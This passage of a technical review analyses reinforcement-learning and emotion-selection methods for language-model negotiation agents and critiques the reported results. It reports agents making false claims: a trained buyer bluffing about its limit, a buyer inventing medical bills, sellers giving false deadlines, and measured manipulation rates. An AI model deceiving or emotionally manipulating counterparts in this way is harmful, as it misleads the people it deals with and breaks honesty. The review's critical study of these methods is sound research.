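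On the electronics data, the model from Priya and colleagues scored 0.84 for strategy congruence with the context, against 0.69 for a fine-tuned Llama model. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated its bargaining efficacy 4.65, against 3.32, and its fairness 4.45, against 3.09. The fine-tuned model lacked both the experts and the rewards, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. The automatic scores also measure the same qualities as the reward, and a gradual concession earns the same strategy score whether it leads to a good deal or wastes money. The ratings are good evidence that people found the replies more skilful and polite, but weak evidence that the model bargained better, because the main results include no prices or agreement rates.

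### Rewarding only the surplus

By contrast, Liu and colleagues prescribed no strategies in their April 2026 study, used no example dialogues, and computed the reward from the outcome. The buyer is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and a frozen copy of the same model plays the seller. They bargain over products from Amazon listings, 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer is told its budget $B$, the seller is told its cost $C$, and both are told the list price.

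At each turn, the buyer writes private reasoning, a message, and a formal action such as an offer of $30, an acceptance or an exit. The seller never sees the reasoning. A negotiation lasts at most six rounds. If it ends in a deal at price $P$, the buyer's reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|},$$

cut off at −1 and 1. With a budget of 50 and a cost of 30, this is exactly the reward in the running example. The rest of the design fixes what happens at the edges:

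- No deal earns 0.
- An offer above the budget, or a reply in the wrong format, ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. (REPO also deducts points for offering too much.)
- The program intercepts any reply in which the seller breaks the format or goes below its cost, so the buyer can't profit from a seller that has lost track of its own limit.

For some products, the budget is lower than the cost, so there is no zone of agreement and the buyer can only do well by leaving. The reward for a deal in these cases is always −1, rather than between −1 and 0 as Liu and colleagues describe it, because the price can't be below the cost and so exceeds the budget by at least the difference between cost and budget.

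Each iteration of GRPO training used 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products. This setup is risky by the standards of the previous sections, because the policy had a single frozen partner, received one reward at the end of each negotiation, and had no KL penalty to keep it near ordinary language.

### Four phases, including a deadlock

The untrained buyer opened close to its budget, and its offers sometimes exceeded it. Training went through four phases:

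1. In the first 12 iterations, the buyer learned to open much lower. Offers above the budget disappeared within the first few.
2. From about iteration 12 to 20, its openings were so low that the talks often failed. The deal rate hit its lowest point, conversations reached their greatest length, and the reward stopped rising.
3. From 20 to 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and closed more deals.
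4. From 30 to 60, its openings fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90 per cent.

One lucky deal can contribute to such a deadlock because GRPO gives the only success in a group a large advantage. This reinforces that deal's low opening offer unless the failed attempts opened the same way. The buyer can escape because a poor deal still earns more than no deal, so when a few of the eight attempts include a timely concession, those attempts score above the rest.

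Recovery also requires groups that contain some deals, so the deadlock in this run can't have been complete. Liu and colleagues describe a single training run, so it is unclear how often runs with other seeds would get stuck.

### What the trained buyer achieved

The researchers tested the buyer on new products, first with the familiar Qwen seller and then with GPT-5.4, an unfamiliar seller. Each share in the table is the buyer's portion of the available surplus in completed deals.

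| Buyer | Reward, Qwen seller | Deals | Share | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 30B | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.84 | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.54 |
| Untrained Qwen3 30B | 0.01 | 73.4% | 0.24 | −0.27 | 60.5% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.44 | 0.18 | 91.4% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 91.2% | 0.37 | 0.11 | 90.6% | 0.14 |

The last column differs from the paper, which gives the trained buyer's share with the GPT-5.4 seller as 0.408, the same as its average reward. The two figures can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed. The paper's figures for this seller fit an average that counts failures as 0, so the last column shows them divided by the deal rate.

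In the running example, the trained buyer's share of 0.84 means a price of about 33, and GPT-5.4's share of 0.44 means about 41. GPT-5.4's price is close to the Nash solution of 40, though Liu and colleagues treat it as a failure to bargain. Every buyer had instructions to spend as little as possible. The trained buyer did better by that standard, but it took most of what a fair division would have left to the seller.

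With the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by nearly half. The GPT-5.4 buyer, which had trained with neither seller, lost 55 per cent of its reward after the same change, so GPT-5.4 is a harder seller and the trained buyer's loss need not mean that it had overfitted to Qwen. The trained buyer still earned more than twice as much as any rival, though it closed 75 per cent of its deals and the GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91 per cent. This lead is the strongest evidence in the study that the trained buyer learned something generally useful.

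The researchers also told the Qwen seller to beg, insult or refuse to budge. The trained buyer earned 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12 respectively, and led every time. The size of its lead is less certain, because the main text and the appendix give different figures for GPT-5.4. With the stubborn seller, for example, GPT-5.4's share is 0.016 in one and 0.034 in the other, so the trained buyer's 0.133 is either eight or four times as large. No one has tested the buyer with people.

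### Persuasion or a low opening?

Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to increasingly sophisticated persuasion, but their printed example supports a simpler explanation. The buyer has a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that is listed at $70 and costs the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer offers $50, then reveals its budget and pays $56, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opens at $10, and the seller immediately replies that it can't go below $30. The buyer then offers $25, the seller asks for $35, and they settle at $30, for a reward of 0.79.

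The buyer's low opening offer led the seller to cut its price from $70 to $30 in its first reply, and the price stayed there through two more rounds of argument. Other negotiations may have gone differently, but to show that the words matter, the researchers would need to keep the trained buyer's offers and replace its messages with neutral ones. If the seller still conceded as much, the buyer would have learned only a concession curve.

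The buyer may not have invented its opening either. Its prompt includes a sample reply with the line "I'm tight on budget. can you sell it for 10$?" The trained buyer's first message for the cologne is "Can you sell it for $10? I'm really tight on budget." The sample is for an item listed at $15, so the buyer did learn to be much more aggressive than the example, but the amount and the excuse were both already in its prompt.

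The study does not measure honesty, and the reward does not depend on it. In the same negotiation, the trained buyer ended with "I can go no higher" when it had $26 of its budget left, while the untrained buyer truthfully revealed its limit and earned nothing. Training may not be the only source of such bluffs, because the frozen seller also claimed a limit of $30 when its cost was $23.24. Counting false claims about limits before and after training would show whether training makes them more common. The private reasoning and known budgets would make this easy.

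### One seller and three buyers

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a seller that talks to three buyers in separate private channels, so it has an alternative to each deal. If one buyer has offered 38, a seller with a cost of 30 shouldn't accept less than 38 from another, and the Nash price with a buyer whose limit is 50 rises from 40 to 44.

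The seller can send seven messages in all and no more than three to any one buyer, so it can't bargain fully with everyone. Frozen copies of the trained buyer from the April study play all three. One has a budget of 40 to 55 per cent of the list price, one has 65 to 80, and one has 100 to 115, in random order. Each must open at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price, so the first offers reveal almost nothing. The seller's reward is

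$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P - C}{L - C}\right),$$

where $L$ is the list price. No deal earns 0, and offering to sell below cost earns −1, as do formatting errors and messages to a buyer who has left. Again there was no KL penalty and no supervised stage.

This time the phases came in a different order. In the first 12 steps, the seller stopped making offers below cost, which had spoiled about a quarter of the negotiations. Until step 30, it mainly learned to close deals, at prices barely above cost. It learned to hold out only after that, without a deadlock like the buyer's, and by step 72 its share of the surplus in completed deals had climbed to about 0.68. The order probably differed because the agents started with different weaknesses. The untrained buyer closed most of its deals on bad terms, so it had most to gain from a better price, while the untrained seller closed only about a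 third of its deals and had most to gain from agreeing at all. The four phases of the April study therefore look specific to that game and starting model, rather than a general law of how negotiators learn.

On new products, the trained seller averaged 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, and made 99.5 per cent of its deals with the richest buyer. Liu and colleagues credit diagnostic probing, in which the seller works out each budget from the buyer's replies. But only the richest buyer can pay more than 80 per cent of the list price, so a seller that refuses to go below that level will find this buyer without working out any budgets. In the printed example, the seller, whose cost is $18.75, answers each buyer with the full list price of $34.99, says it can't go lower, and then sells for $32.50.

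A harder test used five buyers with budgets drawn from one continuous range, free opening offers, and nine messages. The trained seller averaged 0.54 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.40, so the lead shrank from 0.46 to 0.14. The trained seller made 70.7 per cent of its deals with the richest buyer. That buyer made the highest opening offer 63.7 per cent of the time, so the seller could have achieved much of this by following the highest opening offer. The trained seller's advantage came from price. It took 77 per cent of the surplus in its deals, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-5.1, but closed fewer deals (70.7 per cent against 95.1). The buyers were three checkpoints from the same April training run, so they were less varied than the paper's term "diverse" suggests.

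### Were tactical priors unnecessary?

The two studies are good evidence that a designer need not prescribe tactics. Neither agent had a list of dialogue acts, a concession formula or a reward for approved strategies, yet both learned to open with tough offers and concede slowly. The buyer even recovered from a deadlock it had caused by demanding too much. A fixed concession curve might have prevented the deadlock, but it would also have limited what the buyer could learn afterwards.

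The case is weaker if the rules of the game count as a prior, because they contain a good deal of negotiation theory. The reward measures the deal against both reservation prices, although neither side knows the other's. Walking away scores exactly 0, so the buyer learns which deals are worse than none. The untrained Qwen model often exceeded its budget, a mistake GPT-5.4 rarely makes, and the penalty for doing so removed the mistake within a few iterations. The program also stops the seller from giving money away, which removes one of the easiest exploits. Some of these rules may not have mattered. For example, dividing the reward by the zone of agreement changes little if the training program also divides by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, because the zone is the same for all eight attempts at a product.

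Structure alone can't explain the results of Liu and colleagues either. The games of Lewis and colleagues and of He and colleagues had much the same structure, yet their agents ended up repeating demands until people left. Those agents were small networks trained on a few thousand dialogues. Liu and colleagues began with a large language model whose training text presumably covered haggling, opening offers and final offers, and their prompt included an example of a final offer. Their agents therefore had tactical priors from the start, though no one had written them down as rules. The earlier agents failed mainly with people, so the new ones might fail in the same way.

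*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two positions. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models. The successful models made sequences of offers that got different prices from different counterparts. For example, a seller can start high and come down in steps, so that eager buyers pay more. Weaker models did well only when the zone of agreement was wide enough to leave room for mistakes. Bergemann and colleagues also trained smaller Qwen3 models, giving them a warm start before GRPO against a fixed leading model. The warm start is the kind of tactical prior that Liu and colleagues left out, but comparing the two studies' results couldn't isolate its effect because the models, opponents and rules all differ.

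An experiment with four versions of the April buyer could settle the question. All four would start from the same Qwen model, with the sample negotiation removed from the prompt, and would train on the same products for the same number of negotiations, with several seeds each. Two would keep the full rules of the game. The other two would be rewarded for money saved on the list price, with no penalty for exceeding the budget and a seller free to sell below cost. One buyer in each pair would also get a tactical prior, such as a bonus, phased out during training, for staying near a firm concession curve.

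If the tactical prior made no difference under the full rules, it would be unnecessary there. If it shortened the deadlock or helped seeds that otherwise got stuck, but left the final reward unchanged, its benefit would be stability. If buyers without the full rules did badly with or without the curve, the structure of the game would be the prior that mattered. The final test should use people as sellers and count false claims as well as prices. It should also include an untrained Qwen buyer whose offers come from a firm curve, because no one knows how much of the trained buyer's 0.77 that simple rule would achieve.

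## Models that choose the agent's next emotion

Several systems from researchers at Cambridge and Toronto choose the emotion that the agent will express, whereas DialogXpert tracked the other speaker's emotions to help it choose a move. In these systems, a small explicit model picks the emotion and the program adds it to the prompt (for example, "You feel angry"). A language model then writes the reply, choosing the price, the arguments and the words.

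This leaves very little to learn. With seven emotions, a table of probabilities for moving from each emotion to the next has 49 entries, of which 42 are free because each row must add up to 1. A designer can write the table by hand or search for good values over a few hundred negotiations. Neither method changes the language model's weights, so its wording can't drift.

The psychological case for such a table is that people respond to emotion when they bargain. Anger can signal resolve, for example, and sadness can draw concessions. For debt collection, the researchers rely on Liao, Du and colleagues' (2021) study of recorded calls, which found that debtors repaid sooner when collectors evoked happiness or fear, and later when collectors provoked anger or reduced happiness. But the study covers feelings evoked in debtors, while the systems have to select the feelings a collector shows. A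 collector's anger might frighten one debtor and anger another. The study also involved people, whereas the systems' negotiation tests use language models on both sides.

### EQ-Negotiator's payoff table

Liu, Long and Brintrup (2025), in *EQ-Negotiator*, designed an agent for conversations about debt and credit. A classifier labels each message from the client as joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, disgust or neutral. The program then consults a table that gives the client and the agent a payoff from 0 to 4 for each pair of emotions. If $c$ is the client's emotion, the agent expresses

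$$e^* = \arg\max_e\ \pi_{\text{agent}}(c, e).$$

With an angry client, the agent's payoff is 1 for joy, 1 for sadness, 1 for anger, 0 for fear, 2 for surprise, 1 for disgust and 2 for neutral. Surprise and neutral tie, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between them. A program that takes the first maximum in the table's order would choose surprise, which is an odd reply to an angry debtor. Ties are common:

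| Client's emotion | Agent's best payoff | Emotions that earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 4 | Joy |
| Sadness | 3 | Sadness, neutral |
| Anger | 2 | Surprise, neutral |
| Fear | 3 | Neutral |
| Surprise | 4 | Surprise |
| Disgust | 2 | Joy, disgust, neutral |
| Neutral | 3 | Joy, sadness, surprise, neutral |

An agent that always stayed neutral would earn the best payoff for five of the seven client emotions and one point less than the best for the other two. The table therefore adds little beyond an instruction to stay neutral.

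The researchers call their rule win-stay, lose-shift. In game theory, a player using this strategy repeats a move that gave a high payoff and changes one that did not. The formula above does neither, because it depends only on the client's current emotion. EmoMAS, a later system with the same table, adds a shift to the second-best emotion when the last payoff was below a threshold, listed as 2 in its settings. But the highest payoff in every row is at least 2, so an agent that follows the table never shifts.

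The EmoMAS paper bases the payoffs on social exchange theory, in which friendly exchanges benefit both sides and hostile ones hurt both. This explains why two joyful speakers get 4 each and two angry ones get 1 each, but not why two surprised speakers do as well as two joyful ones, or why a neutral reply to anger earns 2 and a sad one earns 1. The payoffs are not measured in money or days, and the client's payoffs never affect the choice. Shuffling the agent's payoffs within each row and running the same negotiations again would test whether the values matter.

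### When the client stays negative

A different rule takes over when at least four of the client's last five emotions are sadness, anger, fear or disgust, so it can't act before the client's fourth message. Liu, Long and Brintrup describe it as a hidden Markov model, a model of a system whose state is known only through the signals it produces. It chooses the emotion $e$ with the highest value of

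$$P(e \mid \text{agent's current emotion}) \times P(\text{client's current emotion} \mid e) \times w(e).$$

The first factor is the probability that the agent moves to emotion $e$, the second links the agent's emotion to the client's, and $w(e)$ is a weight. The paper gives starting values for the first two. Suppose the client is angry and the agent is neutral. Before weighting, staying neutral scores 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035, anger scores 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, and sadness scores 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020. Anger outscores neutral only if its weight is more than 1.4 times the weight for neutral. The paper says that the weights favour negative replies but does not give their values, so readers cannot work out whether the agent would stay neutral or become angry.

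If the agent is angry, staying angry scores 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, and returning to neutral scores 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Neutral would need a weight 40 times as large to be chosen. Two angry speakers can therefore stay angry indefinitely, although the researchers rejected tit-for-tat because it might escalate conflict. The second factor causes this by favouring whichever emotion best matches the client's present one. To calm the client, the rule would need to account for how each reply might change the client's next emotion.

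In the first paper, the classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of about 91 per cent on credit dialogues. The paper did not measure whether the agent's emotions improved negotiations. In its example dialogues, the researchers fixed the tone of the client's questions beforehand, so the client could not respond to the agent's mood.

In a second paper, from November 2025, Liu and colleagues changed the hidden state from the agent's emotion to one of four modes: cooperative, confrontational, distressed or strategic. After each exchange, the program updates its estimate of the creditor's current mode, so it infers the creditor's own strategy instead of the debtor's intentions. This time the researchers simulated negotiations, including some with debtors who threatened, deceived or stonewalled. They report that a model with 7 billion parameters recovered debts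 better with EQ-Negotiator than models more than ten times its size did without it. GPT-4o-mini played every debtor, so the result may not hold for other debtors.

### EmoDebt: improving the table by search

In *EmoDebt* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a creditor and a debtor negotiate how soon the debtor will repay. The creditor starts neutral, then draws each new emotion from a table, using the row for its previous emotion, regardless of what the debtor has just written. The table is first written by hand, and a program then improves it.

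The starting values draw on research into how people's emotions tend to follow one another. They are a weak prior, because the average entropy of the rows is 96 per cent of what it would be if all seven emotions were equally likely. Every entry is a multiple of 0.05, and the rows for sadness and fear are identical.

The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which treats the negotiation as a black box that turns a table into a reward. It does not need a gradient or a way to assign credit to single turns. Each round has four steps:

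1. The program makes 20 random variations of the current table.
2. It runs a negotiation with each variation and records the reward.
3. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the reward of a table from the rewards of similar tables and estimates its own uncertainty.
4. It continues from the variation with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the model expects it to beat the best reward so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

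The search runs for up to ten rounds. Bayesian optimisation usually saves effort by using a statistical model to choose what to try next, but here the program fits the model only after trying all 20 variations. The variations are also large. A probability of 0.20 typically changes by about 0.12 in one round, so the search can soon erase the starting values.

The printed reward formula has an error. The text describes a penalty that grows with both the length of the negotiation and the repayment time, but the formula divides by the repayment time, which would reward a creditor for agreeing to wait longer. Repayment times fell in the experiments, so the code probably multiplies by the repayment time instead.

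The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini as both creditor and debtor. Repayment time is a multiple of the creditor's target, so lower is better for the creditor.

| Creditor | Agreements | Repayment time | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion model | 88.2% | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| Starting table, no search | 83.4% | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Random exploration | 72.8% | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| EmoDebt | 99.7% | 1.7 | 6.6 |

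In the other three pairings of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini as creditor and debtor, EmoDebt's search raised the agreement rate by 12 to 17 percentage points and cut repayment times by more than half.

It is harder to tell whether the psychological values helped. In the paper's results table, the creditor that used them without any search did slightly worse than the one with no emotion model. But the text gives the agreement rate without an emotion model as 68.2 per cent instead of 88.2, which would mean the psychological values added 15 points. The paper's claim of a 46.2 per cent average improvement also depends on the lower figure, and matches the rise from 68.2 to 99.7 in this one pairing. Repayment time has only one baseline, and the psychological values made it worse. To find out whether they helped the search, the researchers would need to run it again starting from equal probabilities.

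In one simple learned policy, a GPT-4o-mini creditor facing a GPT-5-mini debtor moved from neutral to sad with a probability of 0.964. These negotiations lasted four turns on average, so a typical one could use only a few of the table's 49 entries. Instructing the creditor to sound sad might have worked just as well, but the experiments did not include a creditor with a fixed emotion.

### EvoEmo: evolving a buyer's moods

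*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did compare changing emotions with fixed ones. Its buyer uses the same kind of table, but the search starts from random sequences of emotions. The remaining prior knowledge is the list of seven emotions and the assumption that each emotion depends only on the one before.

The program keeps 20 policies, each with its own set of emotion sequences, and has every policy negotiate. It preserves the best quarter and breeds new policies from those with high rewards. For example, it might join the first half of "neutral, sad, sad, happy" to the second half of "neutral, angry, neutral, angry" to make "neutral, sad, neutral, angry". It also replaces some emotions at random. It then counts how often each emotion follows each of the others in the new sequences, and mixes 30 per cent of the resulting table with 70 per cent of the old one. The search lasts five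 generations.

A failed negotiation earns 0. Apart from a constant factor, a deal at price $p$ after $n$ turns earns

$$R = \frac{1}{1+\log n}\cdot\frac{\text{asking price} - p}{\text{asking price} - \text{seller's cost}}.$$

Suppose the seller in the running example asks for 48 and has a cost of 30. With natural logarithms, buying at 38 after six turns earns the buyer 0.20, the same as buying at about 36.20 after ten. The buyer therefore has a reason to settle quickly, even at a slightly higher price.

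The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 as both buyers and sellers on 20 items from CraigslistBargain. The evolved buyers saved the most in all nine pairings and nearly always reached a deal. Among the fixed emotions, anger and disgust worked best on GPT-5-mini sellers, and sadness and fear worked best on DeepSeek sellers. Gemini sellers barely responded to any of them. These differences are evidence that an emotional prompt can change the price, but they suggest that no single table from human psychology would suit all three sellers.

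The comparison with fixed emotions favours EvoEmo, because the buyer's policy evolved against the same seller model that it faced in the test. The printed algorithm also takes a single product as its input, which suggests that each policy evolved on the item it later negotiated for. Evolving 20 policies over five generations involves about 100 practice negotiations, and the buyers with fixed emotions had none.

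In a separate test of the settings, average savings rose from 11.4 per cent after one generation to 41.7 per cent after five. But raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased savings almost as much, from 18.1 to 41.5 per cent. The paper describes temperature in one place as the randomness of the language model's replies and in another as the randomness of the emotions. If it also changed the replies, some of the gain may have come from more varied offers.

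The same doubt applies to the printed dialogues. In one, a buyer sighs about how hard things are and offers $1,500 for a car listed at $3,000, and the seller eventually agrees to $2,500. The buyer's sadness may have helped, but so may the low opening offer, just as the trained buyer's $10 offer for the cologne may have.

This buyer also says that it has only $2,000 left after medical bills, then pays $2,500, and nothing in the reward discourages made-up claims like this. Long and colleagues instead discuss deception by the sellers, such as false deadlines and false claims about a product's condition. They attribute it to EvoEmo's optimisation, but EvoEmo optimised only the buyers. The sellers were ordinary language models with no emotional prompts, so their deception must have come from how those models already play a salesperson.

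### EmoMAS: three advisers and their record

Practising a hundred times is impossible when an agent meets someone new. Long, Liu and Xu (2026), in *EmoMAS*, therefore designed a system that adapts as it negotiates. Three components recommend an emotion at each turn:

- The game-theory agent uses EQ-Negotiator's payoff table.
- The Q-learning agent learns the value of each emotion in each situation. The situation consists of both speakers' emotions, the phase of the conversation, and whether their positions are close or far apart.
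- The coherence agent asks a language model how plausible, appropriate and strategically useful each emotion would be.

The system multiplies each component's confidence in an emotion by that component's weight, adds the results, and picks the emotion with the highest total. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the order above. If the components' confidence in neutral is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, neutral scores 0.36. If their confidence in sadness is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, sadness scores 0.32, so the agent stays neutral. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, neutral would score 0.32 and sadness 0.40, so the system would pick sadness.

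After each negotiation, the system raises the weights of components whose advice fitted a successful outcome. During a negotiation, it adjusts the weights according to how well each component's advice matched the chosen emotion. This second adjustment is circular because a component with a large weight has more influence on the choice, and its weight then rises when its advice matches that choice.

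The researchers rejected policy gradients because the noise would require hundreds of negotiations. Their Q-learning agent also has too little data. It has to learn a value for each of seven emotions in each of 7 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 392 situations, or 2,744 values in total. A hundred negotiations of 15 rounds provide about 1,500 updates, and each update moves one value only a tenth of the way to its target. Most values would therefore stay close to their random starting points.

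The tests covered debt repayment, surgical scheduling, conversations between a rescue robot and trapped survivors, and bedtimes for students. GPT-4o-mini played the other speaker. Each cell gives the percentage success rate first with GPT-4o-mini as the negotiator, then with the smaller Qwen-7B. The last column averages all eight results.

| Source of the emotion | Debt | Surgery | Rescue | Bedtime | Average |
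|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion model | 90 / 85 | 86 / 68 | 25 / 45 | 60 / 36 | 62 |
| Prompt to pick an emotion | 90 / 80 | 77 / 69 | 26 / 42 | 75 / 45 | 63 |
| Game theory | 95 / 70 | 45 / 75 | 65 / 52 | 55 / 40 | 62 |
| Q-learning | 90 / 75 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 | 75 / 40 | 60 |
| Coherence | 85 / 80 | 46 / 54 | 46 / 36 | 46 / 30 | 53 |
| All three, language model decides | 100 / 85 | 80 / 60 | 56 / 55 | 80 / 50 | 71 |
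| All three, weighted by record | 100 / 90 | 84 / 75 | 65 / 60 | 75 / 60 | 76 |

On average, none of the three components alone did better than having no emotion model, but their weighted combination added 14 points. In surgical scheduling with GPT-4o-mini, each component alone roughly halved the success rate, and the combination only brought it back to about the level without an emotion model.

It is surprising that three models that perform poorly alone work so well together. They may offset each other's errors, or the combination may settle on milder emotions and so behave more like an agent with no emotion model. The experiments did not include an agent that always stayed neutral, which would help to distinguish these explanations, or a combination with equal weights, which would show whether the models' records mattered.

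The surgical results may also come from very few negotiations. The paper reports 100 scenarios per setting, but the GPT-4o-mini agent with no emotion model has an average outcome of 85.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 57.1 to 100. These figures equal six sevenths, four sevenths and seven sevenths, the values that resampling seven yes-or-no results with six successes would produce. A hundred such results would give an interval of about 79 to 93. If there were only seven negotiations, the difference between success rates of 40 and 86 per cent could easily be due to chance. The combination's interval is also wide, from 59.2 to 100.

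The outcome scores have another problem in two of the four tasks. The researchers want earlier rescues and bedtimes to score higher, but the printed formulas give higher scores to later ones.

The best evidence for EmoMAS comes from patients instructed to use hostile tactics. When they applied pressure, the combination succeeded in 50 per cent of surgical negotiations, compared with 20 per cent for the agent with no emotion model. It also led by 12 points when patients played the victim and by 10 when they threatened. The intervals here are about as narrow as roughly 100 cases would give, and with that many, the 30-point lead is far too large to be chance. The advantage did not carry over reliably to bedtime negotiations, where the combination led by 10 points when students applied pressure, tied when they played the victim, and trailed by one point when they threatened.

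The negotiator's underlying language model sometimes affected the results more than the emotions did. In a second rescue test, an agent built on Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time with no emotion model. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 25 per cent of the time in the first test. Such a large gap in favour of the weaker model suggests that the success rate measures something besides negotiating skill, such as how readily a model agrees. The preprint of *EmoMAS* (2026) nevertheless calls strategic emotional intelligence "the key driver of negotiation success". The version published at the ACL conference in July changes this to "a key driver".

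The researchers also used GPT-5 to grade behaviour in rescue conversations where the survivor applied pressure. The agents' wording matched the chosen emotion 86 to 96 per cent of the time, so the prompts changed how the agents wrote. With GPT-4o-mini as the negotiator, the manipulation rate was 42.4 per cent for the coherence agent, 51.4 for the combination, 56.3 for Q-learning and 61.5 for game theory. The comparison leaves out the agent with no emotion model, so it can't show whether choosing emotions strategically makes an agent more manipulative.

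## Training with emotion as an action or as a reward

The emotion tables in the last section leave the language model unchanged, so an instruction to sound angry can still produce a vague or timid message. Researchers can also train the language model, using emotion in two ways. The agent can choose its own emotion as an action to get a better result, or the other speaker's emotion can serve as the reward, so that the agent learns to say whatever makes that speaker feel better.

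In a negotiation, the two uses of emotion push the price in opposite directions. A buyer that treats emotion as an action might act disappointed to get a price of 38 instead of 44, whereas one whose reward is the seller's happiness would do best to pay its whole budget of 50. Researchers have therefore used emotion as an action mostly in bargaining, and as a reward mostly in emotional support and customer service.

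### Learning from recorded dialogues

In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to choose an emotion and to express it. They used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on a fixed set of recorded interactions. Jaques and colleagues' chatbot, described earlier, also learned this way.

The main risk is that the recorded dialogues differ from those the policy meets in use. If the recorded buyers always opened between 30 and 40, the data contain no seller's reply to an offer of 20, and any value the program gives that offer is a guess. The policy can also create new situations through its own choices, as when a buyer that learns to refuse more often meets impatient sellers whom the recorded buyers never provoked. Online training would expose both problems in the next batch of dialogues, but offline training collects no new dialogues.

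The researchers used the four tasks from EmoMAS: debt repayment, disaster rescue, surgical scheduling and students' bedtimes. Each task had 80 training scenarios, and a large model, Qwen3.5-Plus, played both sides of each scenario 100 times, giving 8,000 dialogues per task. Before each of the agent's messages, the program drew one of 28 emotions at random and added three sentences about it to the prompt. The counterpart stayed neutral. Random draws suit offline learning because every emotion appears in many situations, so the program rarely has to estimate the effect of an untried one.

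### Choosing among 28 emotions

To train the choice of emotion, the program first gives each recorded dialogue a return,

$$R = \sum_t \left(1 - \frac{t}{30}\right)(c_t - a_t) \pm 2.$$

Here $c_t$ is how far the counterpart moved towards the agent's target in turn $t$, and $a_t$ is how far the agent moved away from it, both as fractions of the initial gap. An agreement adds 2 and a failure subtracts 2.

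Suppose a creditor wants payment in 30 days and the debtor asks for 90. If the debtor gives in completely on the second turn, the return is 0.93 + 2 = 2.93. If the creditor gives in completely, it is −0.93 + 2 = 1.07. If the debtor comes down to 45 days and the talks then fail, it is 0.70 − 2 = −1.30. Total surrender therefore brings a much higher return than holding out and failing. But both score 0 on utility, the researchers' main test measure, which is the percentage of the initial gap that the agreement closes in the agent's favour.

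Implicit Q-learning then estimates which emotions lead to high returns. Ordinary Q-learning favours actions whose value it has overestimated, a problem that Jaques and colleagues countered with a KL penalty. Implicit Q-learning instead avoids searching for the highest estimate. It learns the value $Q(s,e)$ of expressing emotion $e$ in state $s$, and the value $V(s)$ of the state itself, by minimising

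$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(x<0)|\,x^2\,\big], \quad x = Q(s,e) - V(s),$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,e))^2\big].$$

The reward $r$ is 0 until the agent's last turn, when it equals the return. $V$ would be the average value of the recorded choices if $\tau$ were 0.5, but with $\tau = 0.9$, errors where $Q$ exceeds $V$ count nine times as much as errors in the other direction. If half the recorded emotions in a situation are worth 0 and half are worth 1, $V$ becomes 0.9 instead of 0.5. $V$ therefore approximates the value of a good choice, using only choices that occur in the data. The selector picks each emotion with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$, which favours the better emotions without excluding the rest.

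### Learning how to express them

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learns the wording in two stages. In the first, the warm start, Qwen3.5-Plus grades every recorded message from 1 to 10. The program then adds half the dialogue's return to each grade, keeps the highest-scoring quarter of the messages, and trains the small model to reproduce them when given the dialogue and the emotion.

The second stage, Judge Policy Optimization, normalises the grades within each scenario and uses them as advantages. It clips probability ratios at 0.8 and 1.2, as PPO does, and adds a KL penalty for diverging from the warm-started model. PPO measures each ratio against a recent version of the policy, so many small steps can add up to a large change. Judge Policy Optimization always measures it against the same frozen model, so the objective stops rewarding increases in a good message's probability after a total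 rise of 20 per cent. This stage can therefore refine the policy but does little to encourage larger changes.

The judge's instructions make closing the deal the primary objective. They also require the judge to deduct points for empty threats that "the debtor recognizes", so a successful bluff is not penalised.

### What the emotion channel added

The table gives average utility on 20 test scenarios per task, with Qwen3.5-Plus as the counterpart. The last column averages the four tasks.

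| Agent | Debt | Rescue | Surgery | Bedtime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, neutral | 5.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 45.9 | 25.2 |
| Large model, random emotions | 40.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 43.8 | 31.1 |
| Large model, learned selector | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 29.1 |
| Small model, untrained | 8.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.0 | 25.5 |
| Selector and warm start | 69.8 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 51.7 | 39.1 |
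| Selector and judge stage | 51.7 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 23.5 | 37.6 |
| Full method | 72.2 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 52.6 | 50.0 |
| No emotion, warm start only | 55.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 47.6 | 30.7 |
| No emotion, judge stage only | 11.5 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 2.2 | 17.2 |
| No emotion, both stages | 38.4 | 64.2 | 23.7 | 45.9 | 43.1 |

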